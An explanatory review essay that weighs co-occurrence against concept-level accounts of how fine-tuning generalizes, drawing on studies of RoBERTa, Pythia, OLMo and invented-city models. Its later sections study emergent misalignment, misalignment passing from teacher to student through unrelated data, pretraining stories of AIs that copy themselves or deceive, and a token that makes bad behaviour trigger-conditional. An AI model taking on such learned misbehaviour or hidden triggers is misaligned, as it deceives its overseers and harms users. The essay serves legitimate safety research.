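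The other tasks pair four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length or title case. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatically correct ones, so 1 means the model always followed the grammar and −1 means it always followed the surface cue.

The researchers tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, an older model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained 12 of them on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the other was the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. When only one cue was available, most of the models learned to use it, whether it was a surface cue or a grammatical one. When both were available, only the public version used the grammatical cue with any regularity, and even that model often relied on the surface cue.

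A model can represent a feature without relying on it when learning a new task. In persona research, finding a direction for ill will before fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning will use it.

Warstadt and colleagues also measured how strong each preference was by replacing a small share of the training sentences with ones that only the grammatical rule fits. They call this inoculation, which is unrelated to inoculation prompting. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule when 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the sentences were of this kind, while those pretrained on 100 million words needed 0.3 to 1 percent. The dolphin test could use the same measure by counting how many statements about bats it takes before the model stops attributing the gland to sharks.

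Most models ignored sentence length but strongly favored title-style capitals, so a result for one surface cue is weak evidence about another. *Mini Minds* (2023) describes how a later competition for small language models reused 11 of the tasks. Scores were again higher when the training data were consistent with only one cue.

All of these cues are visible in the sentence itself, so a preference for "the" over grammar doesn't show that updates spread along associations from pretraining.

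### Facts learned as word pairs

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) comes closer to this kind of test, because its cue is how often two names appear together. The researchers invented countries, their capitals, and an animal that each capital is famous for. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion.

The researchers taught these facts with two kinds of text. Narrative text states each fact in ten wordings. Referencing text makes the reader work the fact out. For example, it might say that Copperton is red, that two other cities are green and blue, and that the capital of Andoria is red. After training a model on one kind of text, they asked it five kinds of question. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

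| Question | Llama 3 8B, narrative | Llama 3 8B, referencing | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| The same, with options to choose from | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Which of two cities has the faster animal? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
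| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

The models trained on narrative text named Copperton's animal every time but picked it from a list only a little more than half the time. They also gave the right city nearly the same probability after "is not" as after "is". A model would behave this way if it had learned little more than which words go together.

The two kinds of learning also depended on different layers. Zhang and colleagues undid the weight changes layer by layer to see when performance collapsed. After narrative training, answers to the plain question depended on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. After referencing training, both depended on the lowest third.

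They used this to improve narrative training. When they reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their original values and trained again on the same text, Llama's multiple-choice score rose from 58.2 to 71.3 percent and its score on the last kind of question rose from 38.8 to 51.2 percent. Training only the lowest layers from the start gave no such improvement (51.2 and 40.5 percent), apparently because those layers can also store word pairs. So the location of a change isn't enough to identify what kind of change it is.

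It's less clear that the referencing text removed co-occurrence as a cue. Within one passage, Andoria appears equally often with Copperton and with two other cities, but the researchers added those two at random. If they vary from passage to passage, Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while each wrong city appears in only some. With 20 cities, for example, each wrong city would appear in about 11 percent of these passages, so counting co-occurrences over the whole training set would still identify the capital.

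Some of the improvement may also come from practice. The referencing passages list several cities side by side, like multiple-choice options, and require two steps, like the question about Andoria's famous animal. Researchers could check this by teaching one model half of the facts in each way. If the model has only learned a skill, its answers should improve for both halves.

The study shows that fine-tuning on the same facts can leave a model able to use them in many ways or in hardly any. However, Copperton had no associations before fine-tuning, and all the ones tested come from the fine-tuning text, so the experiment can't show whether an update follows associations the model already had.

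### Robins that can dax

Real animals do have associations. In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) ran an experiment similar to the dolphin example. They fine-tuned three older models, including RoBERTa, to judge statements such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. Then they taught each model that one or more animals had an invented property, for instance that robins can dax, and measured how likely it was to judge the same claim true of other animals.

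In 2,400 trials per model, the property spread more within the category than outside it, even when the researchers chose outsiders that were similar according to the model's own embeddings. This control is weaker than it sounds for mammals, because 52 of the 152 animals were mammals and each set of outsiders had to be as large as the set of remaining mammals. About half of all the non-mammals therefore counted as similar.

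The researchers also found six animals that share more properties with another category than with their own: the dolphin, whale, turtle, slug, snail and hippo. Dolphins, for instance, have a lot in common with fish. For these animals too, all three models extended the invented properties more to the animal's own category than to the other one.

This result modestly favors the category explanation. Each model had 48 trials, but these combined eight invented properties with only six animals, so the significance tests make the result look firmer than it is. The measure of overlap came from lists of properties written by people, not from counts of text. The true-or-false statements included some about categories, such as that a dog is a canine, so the first round of training may have taught the models that categories matter.

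Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested all four combinations of category membership and high or low similarity, though with prompts instead of training. For example, they told four chat models that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are. One of their similarity measures came from people's judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. On that measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

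On average, the models leaned towards "yes" for category members, similar or not, and towards "no" for most non-members. Within each group, similarity raised the probability of a "yes". Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people may work the same way, with category membership determining whether a property carries over and similarity determining how strongly.

They then searched the activations for a subspace that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". Copying the contents of such a subspace from one prompt into another should change the answer to match. This worked for 80 to 85 percent of a balanced set of pairs, but for only 63 to 67 percent of the pairs in which category and similarity disagree. They conclude that the models' representations entangle category membership with similarity.

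Some of that drop may reflect the models' own mistakes, since similarity explains many of their wrong answers. The drop was also much smaller with a second measure, based on how another language model represents words in context. With that measure, the swap worked for 86 to 90 percent of the balanced pairs and 81 to 85 percent of the conflicting ones. This measure is closer to association in text, but like the first it doesn't count how often words occur together, and the researchers list co-occurrence-based similarity among the measures they left out.

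### Eight invented creatures

Sobotka and colleagues controlled the associations instead of measuring them. They invented eight creatures with nonsense names and placed them on a family tree that branches three times. The text describes only what each creature does, without mentioning the tree. Siblings share six properties, cousins four, and more distant pairs two. They mixed these sentences into the continued pretraining of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

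One creature also had an extra property that the text never gave to its sibling, and creatures on other branches had extra properties of their own. When tested, the model attributed the first creature's extra property to the sibling more readily than it did those of creatures on other branches.

For each level of the tree, every batch contained a passage that mentioned all eight creatures in random order, so any two should appear near each other about equally often. Direct co-occurrence between creatures therefore doesn't explain the preference for the sibling, which disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. Mehri and Schütze's arbitrary labels rule out a direct link between a city and its new label, and this experiment also controls for the link between one creature and another.

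But the result doesn't distinguish co-occurrence structure from concepts, because the shared properties that define the categories are also the only pattern in the text that connects siblings. Clustering the activations of one OLMo 2 model recovered the whole tree, which would be expected under either explanation.

Models with more pretraining preferred the sibling more strongly, much as RoBERTa's preference for grammar grew with pretraining. Larger models showed a weaker preference. They memorized the individual sentences faster, which may have made grouping the creatures less useful. Emergent misalignment mostly becomes more common as models grow, so the two kinds of spread may not work alike. Another difference is that these models learned the extra property while still learning the tree, whereas a model already has its categories when fine-tuning begins.

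### How to count associations

Tests with real animals require a model with open pretraining text, such as Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, or one of the OLMo models. Raw co-occurrence counts would mostly reflect how common each word is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this, and it works for documents as well as word pairs.

In an invented corpus of a million documents, 1,000 mention dolphins, 2,000 mention sharks and 3,000 mention bats. We would expect two documents to mention both dolphins and sharks by chance, and three to mention both dolphins and bats. The actual counts are 200 and 15, so the PMI with dolphins is ln(200/2) = 4.6 for sharks and ln(15/3) = 1.6 for bats.

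In this example, even bats appear with dolphins five times as often as chance predicts. That might well be true of real text, because both animals find their way by echoes and writers like to point this out. Documents about baseball bats, however, raise the count for the word "bat" and so make the animal's association with dolphins look weaker than it is. Moles might be a better choice than bats, but we would have to check the counts to know.

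Researchers also have to decide how close together two words must be to count as co-occurring. Karkada and colleagues counted within 16 words, which misses a page that describes dolphins in one paragraph and sharks in the next. Counting within whole documents includes such pages, but it also includes alphabetical lists of animals and documents too long to fit in the model's context window (2,048 tokens for the Pythia models). No theory establishes which window is right for a large language model. It would be safest to use only animals that fall in the same cell of the table whichever window is used.

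In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) used whole documents from the pretraining text of Pythia and OLMo 3 to calculate pointwise mutual information (PMI) for 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow. The larger models learned pairs with higher PMI better, but the smaller ones did not. The researchers also had a language model sort thousands of excerpts by what they say about each pair, such as whether they state that moose are large or mention a small moose. The more often the text stated a feature outright, the less flexibly models of every size used it.

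For dolphins and sharks, this sorting could matter more than the choice of window. A sentence explaining that dolphins, unlike sharks, are mammals adds to their association while also teaching the difference between them. If the model did not generalize the gland to sharks, a defender of the surface-statistical explanation could reasonably say that the count measured the wrong thing.

Even perfect counts of this kind would leave co-occurrence structure uncontrolled. Suppose that bats and geckos appear with dolphins equally often, and that the table of associations has these entries for two other words:

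| | milk | sea |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| whale | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| bat | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| shark | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| gecko | −0.4 | −0.2 |

If an update spreads from dolphins in proportion to the inner product of these rows, the effect is 1.0 for whales, 0.4 for sharks, 0.2 for bats and −0.4 for geckos. The effect is 0.6 higher for bats than for geckos, although their direct links to dolphins are equally strong. In the crossed design, that difference would look like an effect of category. The four effects also form a mixed result of the kind described earlier, in which being a mammal adds 0.6 and living in the sea adds 0.8. A defender of the concept-level explanation would attribute these two differences to two concepts.

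Researchers could also match the animals on indirect links by training word embeddings on the same corpus and choosing a mammal and a non-mammal that are equally close to dolphins. If the language model still extended the gland more to the mammal, it would be using something the embeddings had missed. But Nava and Wyart found that the strongest directions in such embeddings already separate broad categories. Matching two animals more completely on the embedding therefore also makes them more alike in category, until there is no category difference left to test. The crossed test can refute an explanation based on direct counts or on one particular embedding, but not one based on co-occurrence structure in general.

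### From mammals to malice

None of the emergent misalignment studies by Betley, Li, Askin, Vetter and their respective colleagues varies a concept independently of its associations, as counted in the model's own pretraining text. Askin and colleagues come closest, varying topic and task independently, but they didn't measure how strongly the pretraining text associates one topic or task with another.

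A version for insecure code might compare how much fine-tuning raises the probability of four kinds of answer:

| | Often found near insecure code | Seldom found near insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | helping someone steal passwords | telling someone to humiliate their husband |
| Not malicious | recommending a password manager | recommending a slow cooker |

If training on insecure code changes a variable for ill will, malicious answers should become more common even when they have little association with insecure code, whereas direct co-occurrence should make closely associated answers more common even when they are harmless. The existing experiments concentrate on malicious answers. Hardly anyone has checked whether this training also makes a model recommend password managers more often, so there is little evidence about harmless answers that are closely associated with insecure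 code.

These tests are harder to run for malice than for mammals. No reference book lists which answers are malicious, so people would have to judge them, ideally without knowing the association scores. The associations are also between whole passages rather than single words, so measuring them requires sorting documents by content, as Mun and colleagues did with their excerpts.

The open models also rarely misbehave. Researchers would need roughly 800 independent answers in each cell to reliably distinguish a 2 percent misalignment rate from that of the Olmo model that Li and colleagues trained on bad medical advice. They could avoid sampling so many answers by writing the answers themselves and measuring how much fine-tuning changes the probability of each, as Nadaf did for pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

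## Experiments that change the pretraining itself

Most of the experiments so far leave pretraining unchanged. Both explanations are claims about how pretraining shapes later fine-tuning, so changing the pretraining is a more direct test. Researchers can keep the text the same and vary what the model learns from it. Any explanation based only on the text then predicts that fine-tuning will generalize equally far in every model. They can also add or remove documents and check whether the same fine-tuning generalizes differently.

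### 278 models trained on the same text

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, designed a task in which they know what the model should learn. Their world contains 5,175 cities, each with two coordinates. The text never states these coordinates. It is mostly statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities identified only by number. A model that learns where the cities are can predict all seven kinds of geometric statement in the text.

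The researchers pretrained a small six-layer transformer 278 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to give the signed angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

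The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A model that always gives the same angle can score 0.10. Of the 278 models, 216 scored 0.205 or less, which Yang and Park count as no real generalization, and only 15 reached 0.30. The others had mostly learned the task they were trained on, since the median model answered 89 percent of new within-group questions correctly.

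Luck during fine-tuning explains only a small part of this variation. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, differences between the pretrained models accounted for 74 percent of the variance. Differences in loss don't explain it either. Models with lower loss generalized somewhat better (r = −0.41), but when the researchers fine-tuned 266 models from checkpoints with the same loss, accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. They also combined the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine. A run's original score predicted neither how well its initial weights did with other data orders nor how well its data order did with other initial weights.

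### Two ways to store the same distances

Models can predict the same text equally well and still generalize differently. In an invented example, four towns lie along a road at kilometres 1, 3, 7 and 10, and the pretraining text gives only the distances between them. One model stores the four positions and subtracts, another stores the six distances as separate facts, and both predict the text perfectly.

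Both models could then be fine-tuned to say which of two towns is further east, using only the pair at positions 1 and 3 and the pair at positions 7 and 10. The first model can learn that a larger position means further east, which also gives the right answer for the towns at 3 and 7. The second model has no such number to use, but it can memorize the two training answers without learning anything about the other pairs.

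In Yang and Park's world, the cities have 10,350 coordinates, but there are about 13.4 million distances between pairs of cities. A transformer of this size has roughly 1.5 million weights, so even the unlucky models could hardly have stored every distance separately and must have learned some sort of map. The researchers' pictures of the models' activations do show maps, which differ markedly between seeds from early in pretraining.

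Any count taken from the corpus is the same for all 278 models, so a rule that predicts spread from corpus counts alone would make the same prediction for all of them and can't explain a sevenfold range. That range is evidence against the direct-count claim and against any version of the structure claim in which the corpus alone determines the compressed summary. The linear theory of word embeddings is one such version. Its best solution is unique apart from rotation, which leaves every inner product unchanged, so under this theory models with different seeds should generalize alike.

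The result does not rule out the claim that updates follow whatever summary a particular model has learned. The four positions compress the six distances into a shorter description than the list. A defender of co-occurrence structure can say that the lucky models found a better compression of the same statistics, while a defender of concepts can say that they learned where the cities are. These accounts can both describe the same thing, as with the months that kept their circular arrangement after their joint counts were deleted.

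### Giving the model a correct map

Yang and Park tested whether the map matters by adding a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the model's activations at that city's name, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. In a control, they shuffled the coordinates so that each city still had its own consistent vector but the map was wrong, and accuracy stayed at 0.17.

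The text was identical in all three conditions, so the improvement must come from the geometry of the added vectors. However, the vectors were also present during the test, and performance fell to chance or below when the researchers removed them. The experiment therefore shows how well fine-tuning works when the researchers supply the right geometry, but it doesn't show that an ordinary model could form that geometry from this text.

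### Copying a representation or copying behaviour

A more realistic test is to copy a representation that another model learned from the text. The researchers took one of the three best models as a teacher and continued pretraining an unlucky model, the student, with an extra penalty:

‖h₅(x; student) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

This is the squared distance between the two models' activations after the fifth layer when both read the same text x. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on the angle task with the penalty still in place. For comparison, they trained students to match the teacher's next-token probabilities instead.

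| Accuracy on mixed questions | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Teacher's behaviour copied | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Teacher's behaviour copied, five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Teacher's representation copied | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Teacher and student already agreed on the most likely next token 81 percent of the time, so the student had little behaviour left to copy. After copying, they agreed 83 to 84 percent of the time. This closeness makes the comparison informative, because next-token probabilities on the pretraining text are the experiment's closest available measure of how well a model has learned the text's statistics. Bringing the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's did not improve fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must depend on something those probabilities don't measure.

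Even with the copied representation, the students stayed far below 0.90. Most of the gain also depended on keeping the penalty on during fine-tuning. Without it, one student rose to 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. But the penalty can't be helping just by preventing change, because holding a student close to its own representation left it at 0.09 or 0.10.

When Yang and Park copied 274 different models into one student, the student's score correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's score under fine-tuning with a penalty that slowed changes to the teacher's representation. But in a smaller test with 29 teachers, the students' gains did not rise with the teachers' scores under ordinary fine-tuning (r = −0.21). Yang and Park suggest that ordinary scores also reflect how much fine-tuning reshapes the representation. That is plausible, but it means that the property passed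 from teacher to student was not quite the one that produced the original range from 0.07 to 0.50.

The concept-level explanation says that fine-tuning changes a variable the model already has. Under ordinary fine-tuning, most of the unlucky models learned the within-group questions well. When changes to the representation were slowed down, many of them could no longer learn even those questions, and accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Under ordinary fine-tuning, then, they seem to have learned the questions by altering their representations rather than by using a suitable variable from pretraining.

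Yang and Park didn't find what makes a representation good. A linear probe's accuracy at reading the cities' coordinates barely predicted generalization, with correlations between -0.16 and 0.16. The accuracy of a probe that read the angle itself, before any fine-tuning, was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.32 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.64 when changes were slowed. This agrees with Mehri and Schütze's forecasts more than it first appears to, because their probe was in effect also reading the answer to the later task.

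### Cities that never met in the text

In another set of runs, Yang and Park changed the text so that no statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The models learned a separate map for each group. The remaining text only weakly constrains how the two maps fit together, and in 30 fine-tuning runs no model scored above 0.20 on the mixed questions.

After pretraining, the researchers trained the models on the missing statements, using all seven kinds of statement with cities from both groups. The two maps blurred into each other but did not form a single map, and none of the 25 runs passed the threshold. Training the models to copy the representation of a teacher model that had been trained on both groups together raised accuracy to 0.32, while training them to copy the same teacher's behaviour left it at 0.08.

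The joint map therefore depended on the two groups of cities appearing together in text. The structure among the months didn't depend on their joint counts because hundreds of other words link each month to a season, but the two groups of cities had no comparable set of links. The teacher's map also depended on co-occurrence, since the teacher learned it from text in which the groups did appear together. The student then got what the teacher had learned through the teacher's activations, without seeing that text.

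The late statements are a problem for an explanation based only on total counts. By the end, these models had been trained on cities from the two groups together, as the ordinary models had, but they generalized no better than before. The late training was much shorter than pretraining, so longer training might have worked. If not, a statistical explanation has to include when a model is trained on something as well as how often.

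### The same test in Pythia

Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M are language models trained on real text, and each has ten public versions that differ only in their random seed. Yang and Park taught them facts about 400 invented people, including which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. They also taught the models to answer "In which country does X live?" for 240 of the people, then tested them on the other 160. The ten versions of the smaller model scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and the ten versions of the larger one scored between 0.30 and 0.54.

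Copying the tenth layer of a good version raised the worst small model's score from 0.222 to 0.403, while a control that held the model close to its own original activations reached 0.256. In the larger model, copying from deep layers beat that control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying from shallow layers added little, and an earlier set of trials with shallower layers and heavier penalties did not beat the control. Copying behaviour again made little difference, although it brought the models' next-token agreement to 92–96 percent.

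This confirms that the deep layers contain something that affects generalization and that students don't acquire by matching the teacher's behaviour. It is less clear that this is a map of concepts, because the people, cities and countries had invented names, so pretraining can't have given the models any representation of who lives where. The students may instead have learned a better way of combining two facts. One of the larger teachers also scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, yet students that copied its deep layers reached at least 0.47.

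### Removing and adding documents about AI

Experiments with real text can change the corpus much more selectively than separating two halves of a map does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the documents about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly mentions of other intelligent non-humans, using a list of terms that flagged 9.3 percent of the main pretraining text. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face difficult choices and behave either badly or well.

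The researchers then described a situation to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and gave it a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had based the synthetic documents on some of these situations and deliberately left out the others.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-out situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
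| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

These results are from the models before post-training. Each condition had a single run because one run takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Most of the differences are large enough to take seriously, but the rise from 45 to 51 percent didn't carry over to the held-out situations.

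The two sets of synthetic documents are quite a good test of whether simple word counts can explain the results. Each document describes what the AI did and explains why it avoided the alternative, so a story in which an AI refuses to copy itself to another server contains many of the same words as one in which it copies itself. Counts of the words that appear near "AI" would be nearly the same for both sets, but the sets moved the models in opposite directions. A statistical explanation therefore has to include at least who chose what, which is close to describing a character.

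The filter is harder to interpret. It kept novels and news reports about human villains, so the model could still learn what deception and ill will are, but it removed the association between AI and bad behaviour. It probably also removed much of what a model needs to form the narrower concept of a treacherous machine, because few documents describe one without mentioning AI. The fall from 45 to 31 percent could come from losing either the association or the concept.

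Renaming the machines in stories where they turn on their makers would separate the two explanations better than deleting the stories. Researchers could replace "AI", "robot" and similar words in every such story with an invented word, perhaps "velk". The model could still learn about treacherous machines, but the text would no longer connect them with the words used to tell the model what it is. If it then behaved as well as a model trained without the stories, the harm from the original stories would have come from the association with those words. If it behaved worse, it would have connected velks with AI assistants through their shared traits.

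These results concern how models behave after pretraining and don't directly show how fine-tuning generalizes. Tice and colleagues report that adding documents about AI, including well-behaved AI, did not protect against emergent misalignment. That fits the idea that narrow harmful fine-tuning draws on characters in general rather than on what the pretraining text associates with AI, but the fine-tuning may also have overwhelmed a weak tendency learned from the added documents.

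Harmless fine-tuning after post-training moved the models back towards their misalignment rates from before post-training. Models whose pretraining text about AI was mostly negative became more misaligned, while those whose text about AI was all positive became more aligned. The content of the fine-tuning examples can't explain this difference. Fine-tuning seems to have partly undone the post-training and brought back tendencies learned in pretraining, which is a different process from a fine-tuned behavior spreading through either a concept or an association.

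In Askin and colleagues' artificial language, when a "misaligned" answer was more common in pretraining, it spread further to other topics after fine-tuning on the hardest task. Misalignment in other topics rose from 20 to 37 percent of the rate in the training topic, so the increase wasn't just the result of learning the narrow behaviour better. The surface-statistical and concept-level explanations would both predict this, because more examples strengthen associations and also give a model more material for learning a general rule.

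### A word with no history

A familiar word's associations are hard to control because it already has so many. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, avoided this problem by adding a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. They trained the model on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode, marked by the token, and behave normally elsewhere. Then they fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt placing it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

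The model trained on a mix of such documents gave misaligned answers 21 percent of the time on new requests for advice and 17 percent of the time on broader tests. A model fine-tuned with the same system prompts, but without the documents or the new token, did so 49 and 41 percent of the time. So the wording of the prompt wasn't enough by itself, unlike in Saxena's experiment, where an instruction to use two arbitrary tags confined most of the misalignment to prompts that contained them.

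Some of the documents described AI systems that deceive people or help malicious users, without focusing on risky advice, and these also reduced misalignment after the risky-advice training. Models trained on risky advice in German or Shakespearean English still carried the style over to other prompts. The token therefore suppressed various kinds of harmful behaviour more than it suppressed other features of the fine-tuning data.

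This selectivity fits both a concept of unsafe behaviour and the statistics of the documents, in which the token appears near many kinds of harm and has no special connection with German. A control could use documents that say AI systems in quarantine mode always refuse harmful requests and that mention about the same harmful subjects near the token. If those documents protected the model equally well, nearness to harmful words would be the better explanation.

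The method also did not work reliably in 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models of the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting reduced misalignment on requests for advice more than this method did. Even without the token, prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour, so other words in those prompts had also become triggers, although the documents gave them no such role.

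### Co-occurrence early and late in learning

The best explanation of a model's associations may change during pretraining. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed small models as they learned to connect words with the things around a speaker. They used transcripts of conversations with children that also describe the scene. Each word had one token in the scene descriptions and an unrelated token in speech, so the model had to learn to connect the token for a book someone is holding with the token for "book" when someone says it.

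For 100 common nouns, the researchers measured how much the right scene word helped the model predict the spoken word:

gain = log P(spoken "book" | scene with a book) − log P(spoken "book" | scene with something else)

If the right scene raises the probability from 0.005 to 0.02, for example, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.4. At many points in training, the researchers also checked how well the number of 512-token chunks containing both of a noun's tokens predicted that noun's gain.

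In transformers, these counts explained the differences between nouns increasingly well at first, then less and less well, although the average gain kept rising. The same happened when the researchers replaced the scene descriptions with images. In LSTMs, an older kind of network, the counts explained more and more of the differences, but the gain remained small. Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers first learn surface co-occurrence and then something richer.

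The conclusion may be right, but the falling curve doesn't establish it. Suppose a model needs to see two tokens together about 50 times to learn the pair. A tenth of the way through training, it has seen the two tokens for "book" together 100 times and the two for "kite" 10 times, so the counts predict which pair it has learned. By the end, it has seen them together 1,000 and 100 times and has learned both. The counts no longer predict which pairs it has learned, even though it learned both from co-occurrence. The average gain would also keep rising as the model learned the rarer words.

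A few attention heads in the middle layers of a 12-layer transformer provide stronger evidence of a general mechanism. They carried information from the scene word to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching them off late in training raised the average surprisal (the negative log probability) of the spoken word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off random heads in the same layers left it at 4.76. The model uses the same heads for many nouns, which it wouldn't need to do if it had only memorized separate word pairs. But the heads might only look up whichever object is in the scene and leave the pairing of tokens to other parts of the network. Training a model on text where the scene and spoken tokens for a few nouns never appear together would show whether it can still connect them.

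By the time pretraining ends and fine-tuning begins, direct counts may no longer indicate how strongly a model connects two common words, even if the model learned everything from the counts. They could still be informative about rare words and facts, which the model may not have finished learning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Neither explanation accounts well for subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues describe the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. According to Yang and Park, this transfer happens only when teacher and student share a base model.

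The simple readout model from the discussion of co-occurrence shows why a shared base could matter. Let the student's readout be u and the teacher's u + δ, where δ is what the teacher learned about owls. When the student trains to match the teacher on an input i, its error is δ·w(i), and one step changes its readout by

Δu = η(δ·w(i))w(i)

The inner product of this change with δ is η(δ·w(i))², which is never negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves the distance in that direction unchanged, whatever the input is about. This holds because both models use the same vector w(i). If the student had different vectors, the same score on i would correspond to a change in some other direction.

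When a model packs many vectors into the same space, the vector for a number sequence will overlap slightly with the vector for owls. If that overlap came from the pretraining text, models trained separately on similar text should share it, and traits should pass between them. Traits generally don't pass between such models, so much of the overlap probably comes from chance in the initial weights and in training. Because of this overlap, a fine-tuning update on one input could change how the model responds to the other, even if no concept or association in the text connected them.

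Askin and colleagues show that the training text needs to contain little for misalignment to pass from teacher to student. They trained Llama students to match misaligned teachers' next-token probabilities on reference mathematics solutions that neither model had written. The students gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model. In another experiment, students wrote their own answers to benign prompts, and the teacher supplied only probabilities for the tokens they had chosen. The students still became misaligned, and just as strongly when the researchers discarded misaligned answers before each update.

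Fine-tuning data doesn't usually come from a misaligned copy of the same model, so this can't be the main explanation of the insecure-code result. It could explain part of the "evil numbers" result, and accidental overlaps may also explain why some of the surprising side effects that Ye and colleagues found didn't appear in other models. Effects that depend on such accidents should vary between pretraining runs on the same text. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning the ten versions of Pythia-410M on one of the texts that cause priming and comparing which unrelated questions each version then answers differently.
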